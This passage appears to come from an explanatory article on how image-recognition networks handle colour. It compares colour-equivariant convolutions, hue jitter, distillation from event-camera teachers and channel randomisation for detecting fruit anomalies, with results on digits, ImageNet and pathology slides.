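On the flowers, CEConv's accuracy peaked at hue shifts of −120°, 0° and 120° and fell in between, because none of its copies matches a shift such as 60°. The design guarantees the same answers at all three peaks, so the high accuracy at ±120° was expected given the accuracy on the original pictures. The 68.2% accuracy in natural colours is more informative, because it shows that the guarantee did not reduce accuracy on this task.

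Jitter raised accuracy between the peaks, and CEConv needed less of it than the ordinary network did. But on ImageNet in natural colours, CEConv scored about three points lower than the ordinary network. Its extra maps need extra weights, so Lengyel and colleagues had to narrow the network to keep its total size the same. Using CEConv only in the first two of the network's four stages avoided the loss and gave an accuracy of 70.0% in natural colours and 62.3% across hue shifts.

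Keeping colour information matters more when the answer depends on it. In another test, the network had to name both a handwritten digit and its colour (red, green or blue). This made 30 classes, some with very few of the 1,514 training pictures. CEConv without pooling scored 91.4% and an ordinary network 71.6%, with the largest gains in the rare classes. CEConv could apply what it had learned about a common red 7 to a rare blue one. With pooling it scored 29.4%, and an ordinary network given greyscale pictures scored 24.2%. A network that recognised every digit but guessed the colour would score about 33%.

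Lengyel and colleagues also gave each of the ten digits a typical hue, 36° from the next, and varied how much individual pictures differed from it. The version without pooling did better while the colours were fairly consistent. The pooled version did better once the standard deviation of each digit's hue reached 48°, because the hues of different digits then overlapped so much that colour was mostly noise.

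### Making the equivariance exact

CEConv is exactly equivariant only with three rotations. With four, 90° apart, some rotated colours fall outside the range an image can store. Rotating the bus's yellow, (240, 190, 30), by 90° in RGB space gives about (61, 275, 124), and the green has to be clipped to 255. Rotating back then gives (222, 183, 35), not the original yellow. Because of the clipping, the recoloured picture is not an exact rotation of the original, so the feature maps don't change places exactly either.

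*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) solved this by recolouring the input instead of the filters. The network makes recoloured copies of the picture in HSL, which stores hue, saturation and lightness separately. (Lightness here is the midpoint between the largest and smallest channels, not luminance.) Adding 90° to a hue always gives another valid hue. The network's equivariance error was more than a thousand times smaller than that of CEConv with four rotations.

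They trained networks on digits with random hues between 0° and 240° and tested them on hues between 240° and 360°. An ordinary network's error rate rose from 1.5% on familiar hues to 57.4% on new ones, while their network with four copies went only from 2.0% to 2.1%. CEConv with three copies did just as well. The ordinary network failed because it had not learned to recognise digits in colours it had never seen. It was not using colour as a shortcut, because the hues were random and gave no information about the digit.

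The 2024 network could also make copies with different saturation or lightness, but these were only approximately equivariant. Saturation runs from 0 to 1, so adding 0.5 to a saturation of 0.8 has to stop at 1, and subtracting 0.5 then gives 0.5. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, removed this limit by placing the values on a circle:

saturation = 0.5 + 0.5 × sin(angle)

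The network changes the angle instead of the saturation, and an angle can always increase further. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the average error for saturation fell from 0.445 to about 0.000005. This low error applies to equal changes of angle, but equal changes of angle can change saturation by different amounts. Adding 30° raises a saturation of 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers a saturation of 1 to 0.93. A uniformly faded photograph therefore may not match any of the network's copies.

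The 2026 network treats hue the same way as its predecessor. In a harder version of the digit test, it trained on digits with hues from 0° to 120° and was tested on hues from 120° to 360°. Accuracy rose from 86.1% to 98.0% as the number of hue copies increased to four, then fell to 90.8% with twenty. Because the network's size was fixed, more copies left room for fewer different features, and the last layer shrank from 20 channels to 6.

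### Slides from another hospital

A failed fix can also help locate a problem. Yang and colleagues trained networks to classify stained lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital not in the training data. The table gives the average error over five training runs.

| Network | Copies differ in | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No copies | 28.9 |
| 2026 design | Hue | 27.5 |
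| 2026 design | Lightness | 21.9 |
| 2026 design | Saturation | 12.1 |
| 2026 design | Hue and saturation | 21.0 |
| 2026 design | All three | 20.0 |

Removing dependence on hue barely helped, while allowing for differences in saturation more than halved the error. Differences in hue were therefore probably not the main cause of the ordinary network's mistakes. This is consistent with the slides, which varied noticeably in saturation between hospitals. Someone who tried only hue jitter might have concluded that colour had little to do with the problem.

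Combining hue and saturation performed worse than using saturation alone, perhaps because the fixed size left fewer filters. These designs also take longer to train and use more memory. A ResNet18 with four copies each for hue, saturation and lightness trained about twelve times more slowly than one with no extra copies and needed about 32 times as much memory.

Across six ordinary image datasets, using four hue copies lowered the error on three, including cars (25.4% to 20.4%) and pets (31.5% to 27.4%), and raised it on the other three. Using saturation copies raised the error on five of the six. A designer should therefore make a network equivariant to a property only if that property varies between the training images and the images it will be used on.

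### Imitating a network that never saw colour

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, reduced dependence on hue through training alone. They used data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness at each pixel. An existing collection contains such recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. A network trained on these recordings became the teacher, and an ordinary ResNet-34, the student, learned from the original colour pictures while imitating the teacher's class probabilities:

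total loss = 0.8 × error on the labels + 1.8 × mismatch with the teacher

In another version, the student learned only from the teacher. Kihara and colleagues compared these two students with seven other ResNet-34s. Three imitated teachers trained on colour, greyscale or pure black-and-white pictures. Three others trained on pictures with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes (adversarial training), on pictures with random noise, or on a set that included extra copies repainted in other styles. The seventh was an ordinary network.

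The table gives accuracy in per cent. The hue average covers ten angles, including the unrotated picture. For the three students with other teachers, Kihara and colleagues report the hue results only in a graph and a description.

| ResNet-34 | Normal pictures | Hue average | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.7 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Event teacher only | 53.5 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
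| Colour teacher | 74.7 | About as robust as ordinary | 63.0 |
| Greyscale teacher | 74.6 | More robust than ordinary | 69.5 |
| Black-and-white teacher | 64.8 | More robust than ordinary | 56.2 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
| Noise training | 74.4 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| Repainted pictures | 72.2 | 62.3 | 62.5 |

The student trained with the event teacher and labels lost 4.3 points between normal pictures and the hue average, compared with 12.1 for the ordinary network. More than half of that improvement comes from the student's lower starting point, since it scored 4.2 points below the ordinary network on normal pictures and 3.6 points above it across the hue angles. The student that learned only from the event teacher was hardly affected by hue and would rank best in the group on retained accuracy alone, but it did worse than the ordinary network on hue-rotated pictures.

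Event data don't seem essential. Another student, whose teacher had seen only the outlines a program found in ordinary photographs, scored 71.1% on normal pictures and 66.1% across the hue angles, slightly better on both than the student whose teacher had seen event data. The benefit also shrank with a stronger training recipe, to 1.8 points across the hue-rotated pictures, while accuracy on normal ones fell by 5.1 points. In tests by Lengyel and colleagues, jitter raised an ordinary ResNet-18's average accuracy across hue shifts on ImageNet by 12.4 points and lowered its accuracy on natural colours by 0.3. The networks and recipes differ, but jitter looks like the better choice if the only aim is to reduce dependence on colour.

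The comparison also shows that a network can favour shape over texture and still rely on colour. Training on repainted pictures raised the network's shape bias from 0.21 to 0.43 but left its hue average almost unchanged. Adversarial training raised the bias to 0.57, the highest of the nine, but also made the network the most sensitive to hue.

### Learning what colour a strawberry should be

Some tasks need networks that rely more on colour. Choi, Would and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Reliable Robotic Monitoring of Fruit Anomalies*, wanted a farm robot to notice diseased or damaged fruit. Healthy strawberries vary a lot in shape, so an odd colour is often a better sign of a problem than an odd shape. Only 153 of the 3,520 pictures the robot collected showed unhealthy fruit, so the network had to learn from healthy fruit alone.

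Their method, channel randomisation, fills each of the three colour channels with a copy of the original red, green or blue, chosen at random. Repeats are allowed, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or 26 without the original order. For example, filling the channels with green, red and red, in that order, turns a strawberry's red (200, 40, 40) into turquoise (40, 200, 200). The network learns to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones, and so learns which colours are normal. To inspect a new fruit, the program measures how far the fruit's features are from those of the most similar healthy fruit in the training data.

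Singh and colleagues also trained a network on images with reordered colour channels, but a reordered image of a bird kept its usual label, so the network learned to ignore the order. This method gives a reordered image of a strawberry a different label, so the network must learn to recognise the order.

The next table compares the method with a simple colour count and with two methods that teach a network about structure, one by training it to predict how a picture was rotated and the other by training it to detect pasted patches. The score is the chance that a method rates a random unhealthy fruit as more abnormal than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

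| Healthy fruit used | Colour count | Turned pictures | Pasted patches | Channel randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe strawberries | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| All strawberries | 0.673 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.804 |
| Apples | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.892 |
| Oranges | 0.854 | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.906 |
| Bananas | 0.856 | 0.973 | 0.858 | 0.992 |

With only ripe strawberries, all four methods did about equally well. Channel randomisation had an advantage when healthy fruit could be ripe, unripe or partly hidden. On apples and oranges, even the colour count beat both structural methods, which is good evidence that colour was the more useful cue there.

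A network might solve part of the training task without learning anything about strawberries, because at least two channels are identical at every pixel in 21 of the 26 combinations. Choi and colleagues also tried reordering the channels without repeats, which removes this shortcut. In a smaller strawberry test, that version scored 0.773, against 0.781 for the version with repeats. The two also scored about the same on apples, but the version with repeats did better on oranges (0.906 against 0.843) and on all three fruits together (0.886 against 0.831). The shortcut therefore did no obvious harm, and the greater variety of altered colours seems to have helped with some fruit.

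### Choosing between the methods

Training the same network on greyscale images is an easy way to find out whether a task needs colour. In the six ordinary datasets that Yang and colleagues used in 2024, greyscale training raised or lowered a ResNet's error by little more than one percentage point. On tasks like these, hue jitter is a sensible first choice because it requires no change to the network's design and doesn't slow down the trained network.

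Full hue jitter is a poor choice if any two answers differ only in colour. It left the robot unable to choose between a red and a blue ball. If the classes differ in colour and some colours are rare in the training data, an equivariant network without final pooling is more suitable, because it can share what it learns about shape between colours. It still needs a recolouring test, because its design doesn't prevent it from relying too much on colour.

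When a network fails on pictures from a new camera or hospital, it is worth comparing the hue, saturation and lightness of the old and new pictures before choosing a repair. If the network must detect abnormal colour, as in fruit inspection, training should make it more sensitive to large changes in hue. Small amounts of colour jitter can help it tolerate ordinary changes in lighting.
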